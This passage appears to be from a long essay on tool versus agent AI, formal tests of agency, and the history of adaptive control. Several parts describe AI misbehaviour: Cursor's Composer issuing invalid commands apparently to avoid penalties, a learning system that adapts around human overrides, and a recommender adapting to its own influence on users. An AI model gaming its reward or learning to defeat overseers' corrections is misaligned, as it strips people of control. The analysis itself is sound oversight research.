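Another defence is to accept that some machines would be dangerous and recommend building a different kind. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

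An agent and a tool both use their data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it or change the settings. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost all modern software, and so could replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain.

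This distinction cuts across the one between fixed tools and adaptive systems:

| | Same rule throughout its use | Rule changes with results |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Route planner with a fixed formula | Cursor's Tab, which suggests edits |
| Acts | Thermostat | Cursor's Composer, which issues commands |

Karnofsky wanted to restrict learning as well. His tool would treat its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more if that would help. He also thought people could have such a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds to produce a new tool.

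An advising system lets its user stop each action before it happens. This gives users real control, but only over their own actions. For example, 1,000 drivers might ask for the fastest way across town. The main road takes 30 minutes, and a side street takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 20 cars on it. A planner that used only the empty street's travel time would send everyone there, and the trip would take 10 + 1,000/20 = 60 minutes. The drivers would cause a traffic jam that none of them chose, even though each freely accepted the advice.

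*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, uses Google Maps to argue against Karnofsky. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google then collects data on that traffic. Gwern assumes that Google also constantly tests variations on its users to increase usage. If so, the system as a whole tries actions and keeps those that score well, though each driver sees only a map. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. On this view, Karnofsky was right that the program that draws the route is a tool, but the description doesn't fit the business that keeps adjusting it.

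### Whether advice can compete

Gwern's main objection is that people won't be content with advice, because they want the result it is meant to help them reach. Waiting for a person's approval also takes time. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, split evenly between the machine and the person checking it. If engineers make the machine ten times faster, the decision still takes 55 seconds, but it would take 5 without the person. However fast the machine becomes, a firm that keeps its checker can at most double its original speed, so the advantage of removing the checker grows as the machine improves.

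People who check a machine's suggestions may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, they at first contributed a good deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. A person who approves every suggestion because the last thousand were good can still stop the machine but no longer knows when to. Something similar could happen with Karnofsky's summaries, which might leave out the drawback the user would have cared about most.

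*Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. If a user asks a very capable advising system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the system itself, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent. The user can refuse, but only by accepting a plan that the system has calculated to be worse.

Gwern also argues that systems that act learn better. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that studied only that collection would have nothing to imitate. A robot that can try its best guess, see the result and try again makes progress. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. In principle, an agent can do anything an advising system can, because it can limit itself to giving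 advice. The best agent therefore can't score lower than the best adviser, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

That conclusion is about scores, and a system that scores better may give people less control. Gwern also draws more from the evidence about learning than it supports. A Go program can learn by playing millions of games against itself and then, with its parameters frozen, only recommend moves to a person. It needed to act only during training, when a bad move did no harm. Many of Gwern's other examples of useful action, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, take place inside the computer and pose no obvious danger. Developers could allow all this and still require approval for actions in the world. The economic argument is more serious because requiring approval would make the system slower.

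Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. By 2026, agents such as Composer were an ordinary commercial product, so Gwern's forecast on this point was much better than Karnofsky's. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies make agents because their users want them.

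Advising systems are still in use, however, and Tab is a heavily used one. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, say that the dominant programme in Silicon Valley treats AI almost entirely as a means of automating human labour, but that nothing in the technology requires this. They attribute the preference partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science, and they think there are good technical and economic reasons for AI that works alongside people. If they are right, customers or governments could still shift the balance towards such AI. Gwern allows for this too, since he expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

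So far, the ability to act has spread much more widely than learning during use. Developers usually freeze the models inside agents too, so an agent that keeps no memory of its results is a fixed tool, although Karnofsky would not have called it a tool.

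## Definitions of agency and the systems they include

Karnofsky distinguishes agents from tools by whether a system acts, Dron by whether it organizes the work, and Harari by whether it makes decisions. All three classify much the same machines, which suggests a third position, in addition to Wiener's and Samuel's, that the distinction depends partly on how one describes the system.

Several researchers, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have formalized this idea. They use *agency* to mean roughly a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is separate from whether the system could deserve blame.

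Their starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its material and the laws of physics, and in the design stance, from what it was built to do. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. People take this stance toward a chess program when they say it wants to trade queens. Dennett judges the stance by whether it is useful, so it doesn't matter to him whether anything inside the program resembles a desire.

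### Which description fits better

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A "device" description states directly which output follows which input. An "agent" description names a goal and supposes that the system picks the actions that best achieve it, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer begins by treating the two kinds as equally likely, works out how probable each would have made the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

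P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The device description can lose even though every behaviour matches some table of inputs and outputs, because the observer averages over all the tables the system might have followed and all the goals it might have had. A kind of description that could fit almost any behaviour therefore gains little support from fitting the behaviour observed.

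Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴ tables, or about 280 trillion. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path a probability of about 12 in a million, and the device descriptions about 13 in a billion. Any particular path is unlikely, but the first probability is some 940 times the second, so the observer should be 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one.

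Another triangle set off toward one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. If the observer assumes that agents stick to one goal, this path favours a device by about a trillion to one. The same path favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one if the observer allows that agents sometimes change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and call the probability subjective.

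Their method also has a setting that they adjust by hand. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its starting weight. Adding a penalty for the computing time a device needs may make nearly everything look like an agent, because the calculation doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They propose penalizing goals more heavily, for example by counting each goal's length twice. The only apparent reason for choosing twice is that the results then look sensible.

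The informal examples mostly match intuition. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes a move for a given position, is purely reactive when run without search. Still, describing it mechanically would take an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it.

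AlphaGo's network, with its weights frozen, is also an example of agency without adaptation. It is a fixed tool, yet it fits the description of an agent better than a thermostat does. Describing it as an agent that plays to win lets an opponent predict that she will lose, but not which moves the network will make.

Even this much prediction requires the observer to have listed the right goal. Cursor's engineers expected Composer's goal to be finishing the programmer's task, and by that standard its invalid commands were mistakes. The same commands look competent if the goal was to avoid penalties. Observers who fail to foresee a strategy have probably left its goal off their list.

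### Moving the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideally suited to stopping the water, but only by accident. The method also struggles when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of that choice is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it.

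Under one proposed definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. The definition excludes a rock in a pipe, since the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

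Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right and finding it there, or by slipping left and finding it there:

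0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so it goes right. If someone then moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that finds this out starts going left. Before the move, a clockwork mouse that always runs right would have looked identical and reached the cheese just as often, but afterward it succeeds only 30% of the time.

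Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general test by describing a system at two levels. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single trial: which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it eats. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it comes about. The three mechanisms here are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes an object-level variable, while permanently moving the cheese changes a mechanism variable, and the mouse can learn about that change over repeated trials.

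The test then goes as follows:

1. Change one mechanism, such as the location of the cheese, and keep the others fixed, apart from the mouse's own rule. Give the mouse enough trials to discover the change.
2. Check whether its rule has changed. The clockwork mouse fails here.
3. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its effects, for example with a floor that carries it to a random square whatever it does. If its rule no longer responds to where the cheese is, then it had been responding because of what its choices achieved.
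4. To find out what the mouse is after, reconnect its choice but hand out cheese at random, regardless of where it is standing. If it stops caring how slippery the floor is, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Given certain assumptions, this procedure provably identifies which agent makes each decision and for what goal. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available option. Real learners take time to improve and make mistakes, so a system that fails to adapt may only have needed more trials, and the test strictly requires infinitely many. The method also can't separate two agents that share a goal. In one of the paper's examples, it identifies a person and a robot acting to satisfy her preferences as a single agent, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether the person is still in charge.

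A system that passes the test is easier to control in some ways and harder in others. The mouse's owner can redirect it by moving the cheese, without touching the mouse, just as the makers of the feed with calm and angry posts redirected the feed by changing its score. Once she knows that the mouse wants cheese, she can also predict what it will do in arrangements she has never tried.

Suppose someone tries to keep a clockwork mouse and a real mouse away from cheese by tampering with the floor, so that each mouse goes the opposite way from its choice three times in four. The clockwork mouse's success rate drops from 70% to 30%. The real mouse learns to choose left when the cheese is on the right, and is soon back at 70%. *Discovering Agents* analyses a more general case in which a person can override a learning system's actions, and there too the system's best rule for choosing actions usually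 depends on how the overriding works. So a correction that doesn't change the system's goal may stop working once the system has learned about it.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat as it was. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooler and keeps it on as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt to the new effect of its actions, so by Kenton's definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

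The same is true of most policies produced by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it carries on as before when its actions start to have different effects. Its training process is an agent, because training in the changed world would have produced a different policy. Kenton's group regard this as an insight. They think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, and that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to examine that process.

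This verdict partly supports Samuel, since a thermostat's purpose does belong to the engineer who put it there. But when a training procedure adapts a system, the engineer may not know what the system is adapting to, as Cursor found with Composer.

Control engineers described a case like the swapped heater decades earlier. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1960s, contrasts a servo, a simple feedback device that follows a signal, with a human operator doing the same task by hand. When someone reverses the sign of the input, the servo's corrections increase its errors and it begins to oscillate. The human operator reverses his response in less than half a second.

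The result of any such test depends on which variables one includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer and its blueprint. If a diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the test identifies the blueprint as a decision and accuracy as the goal. If the diagram leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out accuracy, the goal becomes producing that particular thermometer. None of these results is a mistake, because each is the answer to a slightly different question about the same event.

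Other descriptions are mistakes, though, and can affect safety. In 2021 Tom Everitt, later a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, and others proposed a way to stop recommender systems from changing people's opinions to get more clicks. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. Their diagram showed no incentive to influence the user. But if engineers build that model from past click data, as they commonly do, the data already reflect how people react to recommendations. A change in how easily people are swayed would then change the predicted clicks, which would change the system's policy. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the model comes from such data, so the difference is visible only in a diagram that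 includes the mechanisms.

### Every system is adaptive to something

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from variables to agency as a whole. They adopt four conditions, largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and others. A system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the four choices a *reference frame*.

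They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one might count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and point out that Kenton's test gives an answer only after somebody has chosen the variables. Goals are even harder to identify, because one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem also has a mathematical version. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so every behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward perfectly. Observers need some further principle to rule such goals out.

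The fourth condition matters most for distinguishing fixed tools from adaptive systems. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A policy that assigns an action to each situation is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but fixed if only a change in which action it assigns to a situation counts.

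Some of Zadeh's contemporaries thought that this made the word meaningless. Peterson, DeVries and Melsa, in *Memory Systems Study*, an annual report to the Sandia Corporation for 1962–63, read him as calling a system adaptive if it performs satisfactorily for a specified set of inputs and requirements. They complained that "adaptive" would then just mean "successful", and every control system would qualify. (They also disliked a rival definition, by which an adaptive system is one designed from an adaptive point of view.) The complaint is fair if the word is used alone, but it has less force if one specifies what the system is adaptive to, as Zadeh wanted. A pilot who knows that her autopilot is adaptive to gusts of up to 50 kilometres an hour knows when to take over, which she couldn't learn from the word "adaptive" alone.

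In *Living in an Uncertain Universe*, Gaines recalls drawing on Zadeh's approach in the 1960s for a theory of learning controllers whose internal workings the designer neither knew nor directly controlled. The designer would steer them by choosing how to present their inputs, the order of their training tasks, and some initial instructions in words.

Engineers learned to control adaptive machines even though they disagreed over what "adaptive" meant. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes many definitions from the 1950s, which differed over what adapted, to what, how fast and from whose viewpoint. Much of the early work was on autopilots for aircraft that flew in widely varying conditions. One popular rule for adjusting a controller's settings turned out to cause instability, especially with a delay between measuring an error and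 correcting it. From the mid-1960s, engineers developed rules that they could prove to be stable, and in the 1980s they extended the guarantees to cover outside disturbances and effects missing from their equations.

These results suggest that a machine can change its own settings in use and still be controlled. But the proofs assume that engineers know the form of the equations that govern the aircraft and lack only some of the numbers, and nobody has such equations for the users of a news feed.

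### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary. They say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof of their claim, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They mention one candidate, Dennett's principle of usefulness.

A practical purpose often requires a particular frame, even if logic may not. Suppose a clinic buys a program that reads X-rays, tests it in January, and wants to know whether the results will still hold in June. The program's parameters stay fixed while it runs at the clinic, but each month the vendor sends a new version trained on doctors' corrections. The system is a fixed tool if the clinic counts only the installed program, but an adaptive one if it also counts the vendor. Both descriptions are true, but a clinic that relies on the first and skips further tests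 may be badly wrong about June. For its purpose, the clinic has to include in the system everything that could change the program's output between tests.

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), another formal account of agents, judgments about agency also depend on what one counts as outside the system, at what scale one looks, and over how long a period. These choices are part of stating the question, and comparisons between systems are meaningful when the choices match. *Adaptive Control Theory* similarly concluded in the 1960s that every controller is adaptive in some sense, but that once people agree on a point of view, they can measure how adaptive it is by well-defined procedures.

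The frame people need depends on what they can change. Cursor can change the reward that trains Tab, so it has to steer the training process. A programmer who uses Tab can only accept suggestions, reject them or switch it off, so for her, Cursor's decisions are part of how the product behaves. Sellers may prefer whichever frame makes a product look most stable. A buyer can guard against this by asking what the frame leaves out and how often those parts change.

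The usefulness of the intentional stance is a less reliable guide to agency if "useful" means whatever comes naturally to people. *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* points out that people tend to recognize agents by their bodies and self-propelled movement. A recommender system has neither, although it pursues its objective effectively and learns fairly well. Crook, the paper's author, worries that people deal with such a system without noticing that it is pursuing anything, and so don't protect their own goals as they would against a pushy salesman. The intentional stance would be useful to those users, but nothing prompts them to take it.

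Crook rates modern AI systems on eight dimensions and considers them neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents. Two of the dimensions are flexibility (behaviour that depends on context) and learning (behaviour that depends on experience). These two are hard to distinguish in a frozen language model during a long conversation, because the model's earlier successes and failures are part of its context.

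### A frozen language model in conversation

Suppose a chatbot with frozen parameters can search either of two archives to find documents for a user. For ten requests, the first archive has what the user needs. Then somebody swaps the archives' contents, and after two failed searches the chatbot starts using the second archive, even though its parameters have not changed.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) has a notation that helps here. An agent's action at time *t* is

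*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ),

where *o* is what it currently observes, *m* is its memory and θ is the underlying model. After each action the memory is updated by a second rule, *m*ₜ₊₁ = μ(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ). In the archive example θ is constant and *m* holds the conversation so far, including the two failures. If the chatbot's rule is the whole function π, then the rule never changed. If its rule is what it does with the next request for a document, then the rule changed after the second failure.

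The observer in Orseau's method sees only behaviour, so it does not matter whether the parameters are frozen. "It is trying to find the documents" explains the switch in a few words, while a device description would need a response for every possible run of successes and failures. The agent description should therefore work well, at least for this conversation. If someone asked the same chatbot to continue a list of odd numbers, the device description "add two each time" would work well. If she switched from asking for documents to asking for a poem, the observer would have to allow for a change of goal, as with the triangle that turned round.

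Whether a chatbot counts as an agent under Kenton's test depends on what counts as a trial. *Discovering Agents* says that frozen policies are generally not agents, but it counts humans as agents because they would adapt if suitably informed, and notes that one can inform them in ordinary language. A chatbot would also adapt if informed this way. If each request is a trial, the chatbot passes the test, because swapping the archives changes a mechanism and the chatbot adapts to the change. It fails if each conversation is a trial and one looks only at the first search, because every new conversation starts with the first archive again, however many earlier conversations found it useless.

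Miehling and colleagues, whose definition of agency builds on Kenton's, would say that the chatbot adapts to context. This seems reasonable if we also state how long the adaptation lasts.

On Abel's view, one has to choose a frame before asking whether the chatbot is adaptive at all. The main choices lead to different jobs for whoever is responsible for controlling it:

| What one counts as the system | What changes with results | How to keep tests up to date | How to remove what it has learned |
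|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters alone | Nothing | Test once and keep the same file | Nothing to remove |
| The model during one conversation | The text it has to work from | Test long conversations as well as first replies | Start a new conversation |
| The model and a stored memory | The memory, from task to task | Test again as the memory grows | Edit or erase the memory |
| The model and the company that retrains it | The parameters, with each version | Test every version | Return to an earlier version |

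Without a stored memory, the frozen chatbot is still a fixed tool, since the whole conversation counts as its input. But its behavior is harder to predict than a thermostat's. If each request either succeeds or fails, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible histories by the twentieth request, and the chatbot could respond differently to each. Testing only its first reply covers one case. Real conversations vary in far more ways, so the chatbot remains difficult to predict even with its parameters frozen. Freezing them does make correction easy, because starting a new conversation removes everything the chatbot picked up in the old one.

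A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much of the adapting people still do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a graded measure of how many of the decisions that govern a system's behaviour the system makes without a person adjusting it from outside. The measure applies to a stated set of tasks and contexts, and it requires that new adaptations not destroy the system's skill at earlier tasks. The chatbot decides which archive to search, but people decide what it keeps between conversations, when to retrain it and what to reward. A company could hand it these decisions one at a time. The chatbot would become more adaptive at each step, but no single step would clearly make it a different kind of system.

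## Whether adaptation reduces control or passes it to others

Wiener thought that a machine which learns escapes its makers' control, and Samuel thought that its makers control it through the score they set. Both can be right about the same machine, because whoever shapes the outcomes it responds to can steer it, and that person need not be one of its makers.

In the feed with calm and angry posts, users click 8% of the angry posts and 5% of the calm ones, so the feed learns to show mostly angry posts. Suppose somebody who prefers calm posts sets up bots that click every calm post they see and no angry ones, and that the bots account for 3% of all views. Calm posts now get a click 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 100% = 7.85% of the time, and angry posts 0.97 × 8% = 7.76%, so the feed shows mostly calm posts to everyone. The bots' owner can do this without access to the code or the score. The bots would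 not change what users see if the feed followed a fixed rule of showing half of each. The makers of the adaptive feed can still change the score, but an outsider now also influences what it shows, possibly without their knowledge.

### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. A system's *plasticity* is how much its observations influence its actions. Its *empowerment*, which other researchers introduced as a measure in 2005, is how much its actions influence what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can bring about more outcomes.

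Both quantities are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. To find the plasticity, an onlooker asks at each step how uncertain she is about the system's next action if she knows only its past actions, and how uncertain she would be if she also knew what it had observed. Plasticity is the sum of the differences. With H for uncertainty, A for actions and O for observations:

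plasticity = Σᵢ [H(Aᵢ | earlier actions) − H(Aᵢ | earlier actions and observations)]

empowerment = Σᵢ [H(Oᵢ | earlier observations) − H(Oᵢ | earlier observations, and actions so far)]

These formulas describe one system in one set of surroundings. The general definition of plasticity takes the highest value over all the surroundings considered, so adding more can raise it but never lower it. A machine that always does the same thing has zero plasticity in any surroundings.

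The main result is that a system's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. The proof is little more than relabelling, because the system's observations are the environment's outputs and its actions are the environment's inputs. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. The feed responds to the people and programs around it exactly as much as they, taken together, influence it.

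This suggests that adaptation doesn't simply destroy control. If nothing a system observes can affect what it does, people can't steer it by what they show it, so they have to rewrite it or switch it off.

Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment limit each other. Over the same *n* steps, their sum is at most *n* times log₂ of the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, and in the rooms between, it works some of the time.

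In a simplified version, the mouse stays in one room and sets the lever to "on" or "off" at each step, so the limit is 1 bit per step. In the middle room, the light follows the lever half the time and a coin flip the other half, so it matches the lever 75% of the time. A mouse that sets the lever at random has no plasticity, and one that always sets it to match the light's last state has no empowerment.

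| Bits per step | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of the mouse that sets the lever at random | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Plasticity of the mouse that copies the light | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

A mouse learns the most on the left and can control the most on the right. But the limit on doing both applies only within the same stretch of time. A mouse could spend the morning watching the coin tosses on the left and the afternoon working the lever on the right. So the result doesn't imply that a system that has learned a great deal must have little influence afterwards. A system well below the limit can also increase its learning and its control at the same time.

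### What the measure leaves out

Plasticity measures all influence, wanted or not. The makers' penalty for complaints, the users' clicks and the stranger's bots all add to the feed's plasticity, so the total doesn't show how much of the influence comes from people who ought to have it.

The measure also concerns information, not the size of an effect. Abel and colleagues point out that a system has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because the environment could not have done anything else. By the mirror result, a deterministic system has zero empowerment, at least when considered alone. A thermostat could keep a house warm all winter and still have zero empowerment, because anyone who knows the temperature readings already knows what it did. It can have a positive score only if we consider other ways of running the heating. This is a problem for their suggestion that something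 is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment, unless the alternatives are specified.

A thermostat has plasticity if the weather is unpredictable, because the temperature affects what it does. So the basic measure doesn't separate systems that learn from devices that only react. The paper sketches a variant that would, by measuring how much observations influence the system's choice of policy instead of its actions. A thermostat scores zero on this variant because its policy never changes, while the learning feed scores above zero. One still has to decide what counts as the policy, which raises the same difficulty as before for a frozen chatbot in a long conversation.

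Nor can anyone yet read these numbers off a working product. The paper leaves efficient ways of estimating them from data to future research.

### A controller that finds its own setting

Outside influence on a system may have good or bad effects. Control engineers study the narrower question of whether a machine that adjusts itself will stabilize, and in some cases they can prove that it will.

Let *x* be how many degrees a chemical reactor is above its intended temperature. Left alone, *x* changes at a rate *ax*, so if *a* is positive, a reactor that is slightly too hot heats itself further. A controller adds a correction *u*:

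dx/dt = ax + u

The engineers don't know *a*. If they use a fixed controller, u = −kx, where *k* is a constant called the gain, then dx/dt = (a − k)x, and the error shrinks only if *k* is greater than *a*. If they choose k = 2 and *a* turns out to be 5, the error grows about twentyfold every second.

An adaptive controller also uses u = −kx, but raises *k* for as long as there is an error:

dk/dt = γx²

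Here γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works for any *a*, pick any number *k\** greater than *a* and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/2γ

V is never negative. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x(a − k)x + (k − k\*)x² = −(k\* − a)x²

The terms containing *k* have cancelled. Since *k\** is greater than *a*, V never rises, so neither *x* nor *k* can grow beyond limits set by their starting values. V also can't fall below zero, so its total fall is finite, and therefore x² adds up to a finite amount over all time. Because *x* and *k* are both limited, *x* can change only so fast, which rules out an error that keeps returning in ever briefer spikes. The error therefore goes to zero. The controller doesn't use *k\**, which appears only in the proof.

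For example, let γ = 1 and start with x = 1 and k = 0. Dividing one equation by the other gives x² = 1 + 2ak − k². If *a* is 1, the error rises to 1.41 degrees before it falls to zero, and *k* settles at about 2.41. If *a* is 5, the error rises to 5.1 degrees before it falls, and *k* settles at about 10.1.

Adaptation improves control here. The engineers can predict where the temperature will end up without knowing *a*, and no fixed gain would let them do this for every *a*. But they can't predict how far it will stray on the way. A reactor that fails 4 degrees above its intended temperature would survive in the first case but not the second, though the proof covers both.

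The proof also assumes that the correction pushes in the intended direction. If a technician connects the valve backwards, the equation becomes dx/dt = (a + k)x. The controller responds to the growing error by raising k, which makes the error grow faster.

### How a proved controller can fail

Real controllers act on a gauge reading, which includes some noise. If the reading is *y*, the gain *k* grows at the rate γy². A square is never negative, so *k* can only rise, and it would level off only if the reading settled at zero, which persistent noise prevents. Rapid noise with a typical size of 0.1 degrees raises *k* by about 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour, even if the reactor is at exactly the right temperature.

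A very large gain wouldn't make the reactor unstable in the equations above, but those equations omit the delays and vibrations of real equipment, which engineers call *unmodelled dynamics*. Suppose that *a* is 1, and that the amplifier and the valve each lag by about a tenth of a second. The controller then works only if *k* is between 1 and 16.2, according to a standard stability calculation. The hum pushes *k* from 2.4 to above 16.2 in about 23 minutes. The corrections are then so strong, and come so late, that they add to the error. The temperature swings more and more widely, and the swings raise *k* even faster because *k* grows with the square of the reading.

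The same weakness affected the leading methods of the day. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined a wide class of controllers that other researchers had recently proved stable. The proofs assumed that engineers knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and the response. They also left out persistent disturbances such as electrical hum. The paper showed that if engineers have missed some lags and a disturbance persists, however small, the controller's parameters drift until the machine becomes unstable. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. In the reactor example, halving the hum would lengthen the time from 23 minutes to about 92.

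In one simulation, the controller was designed for a machine with a single stage of lag, but the machine also had a faster part that the design left out. The command was constant, and a disturbance a quarter of its size acted on the output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple while one of the controller's parameters drifted, until the system became unstable. Before then, anyone watching only the output would have thought the controller was working. In another pair of runs, a rapidly varying command made the system unstable, while one that varied half as fast let it settle, so a dangerous controller could have passed a test at the slower speed.

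This is a difference in kind from fixed tools, at least for those controllers. Rohrs and colleagues note that disturbances don't affect whether a system with a fixed linear controller is stable, so engineers can prove stability first and deal with disturbances afterwards. That method fails if a disturbance can change the controller itself. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed the fault.

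Later work reduced the difference. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proved a condition under which slow adaptation is stable. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) solved the problem of unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose full internal state can be measured. It used a rule that keeps the adapting parameters within a boundary.

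In the reactor, the engineers could cap *k* at 10. The hum would then push *k* up to 10, which is safe if *a* is 1 and the lags are as they supposed. If *a* were 12, a cap of 10 would guarantee failure. So with adaptation the engineers don't need to know *a* exactly, but to use it safely they still need to know roughly what *a* could be.

### The X-15 crash

The best-known in-flight failure of an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams died in an X-15, an experimental rocket plane. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

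The X-15 was well suited to adaptive control because the effect of its control surfaces changed so much during a flight. They did little in the thin air near the top, but within minutes the aircraft was back in denser air, where a small movement could turn it sharply. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. On the third, a controller called the MH-96 set them automatically. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the MH-96 monitored the control signals for oscillations at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gain if the oscillations were too large and otherwise raised it. Unlike the reactor's controller, it could lower its gain, but it was designed to keep the gain as high as it safely could.

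The controller worked well for most of its time in use. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry. They usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the gains adjusted to make up for it. This adjustment was useful, but it could also hide a failure that a pilot may want to know about.

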